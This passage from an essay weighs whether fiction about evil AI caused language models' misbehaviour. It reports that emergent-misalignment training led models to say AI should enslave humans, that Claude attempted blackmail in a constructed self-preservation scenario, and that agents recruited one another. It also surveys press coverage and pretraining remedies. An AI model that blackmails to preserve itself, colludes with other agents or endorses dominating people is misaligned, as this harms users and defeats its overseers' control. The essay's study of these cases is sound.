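Models have produced text closer to the robots' speech in research on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues, who described the effect in 2025, trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the resulting models then answered questions unrelated to code with statements that AI should enslave humans, which is a claim to rule, as in the argument from superiority.

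The researchers hadn't told the models to say this, but had deliberately trained them to do harm, and users asked questions that invited an opinion. One plausible explanation is that this training pushed the models towards the character of a villain, and that during pretraining they had learned what a villain would say. If so, stories about rebellious machines might explain the models' wording better than their behaviour. Tice and colleagues tried to prevent emergent misalignment by adding examples of well-behaved AI during pretraining, but this didn't work.

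None of these models tried to recruit a human, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident recruited only one another.

### Who got the blame

Anthropic stated its claim with varying confidence. Its technical post said "most likely" and named science fiction, while its short article for the public didn't mention science fiction as a source. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes a post on X in which the company wrote that it believed the behaviour originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", a category much broader than novels and films.

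The headlines of Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) both attribute the claim to Anthropic, but they leave out the company's uncertainty and the gap in its own training. IFLScience reported that the culprit was "science fiction writers". The Next Web's article was more careful than its headline, calling the explanation plausible but possibly incomplete.

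On 3 October 2026, Silicon Canals corrected an article that had treated science fiction as a proven cause of the blackmail. The corrected version says that Anthropic's work doesn't isolate science fiction as the cause and gives no factual basis for holding novelists responsible. It adds that the 96 per cent figure applies to one constructed scenario, not to Claude's ordinary conversations.

Critics thought that Anthropic was avoiding responsibility. Futurism accused it of blaming the internet for its own product. That fits Anthropic's post on X better than its technical post, which says plainly that the company's safety training had a gap. But the accusation is partly fair, because Anthropic chose the training text and decided when the model was ready. IFLScience also mentions the company's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, some of whom might object to being blamed for what a model learned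 from books.

The episode also created a new problem for people who warn about AI. If writing about dangerous AI makes AI more dangerous, each warning does a little harm, as does each new takeover film. Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk replied to Anthropic's findings by asking, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, and added that he might have contributed himself.

The evidence doesn't support asking people to stop writing stories about rebellious AI. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of good behaviour improved models' behaviour far more than removing discussion of AI did, and it worked even when that discussion was left in. Many of the examples show an AI that considers doing the wrong thing and decides against it. Data's story in *Star Trek: First Contact*, in which he considers the Borg Queen's offer before refusing it, fits this pattern well. People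 have begun to produce such stories for models to learn from, and a group called Hyperstition supplied Tice and colleagues with hundreds of thousands of them.

Earlier arguments about the bad influence of science fiction were mostly about human readers. Werdmuller (2025), in *China Miéville says we shouldn't blame science fiction for its bad readers*, agreed with the British novelist and was thinking of people in Silicon Valley. Science fiction is easier to defend when the reader is a language model. An engineer who admires HAL has misread *2001* on his own, but a model learns whatever its developers' training rewards, and they can add a story in which the computer, unlike HAL, opens the door when asked.
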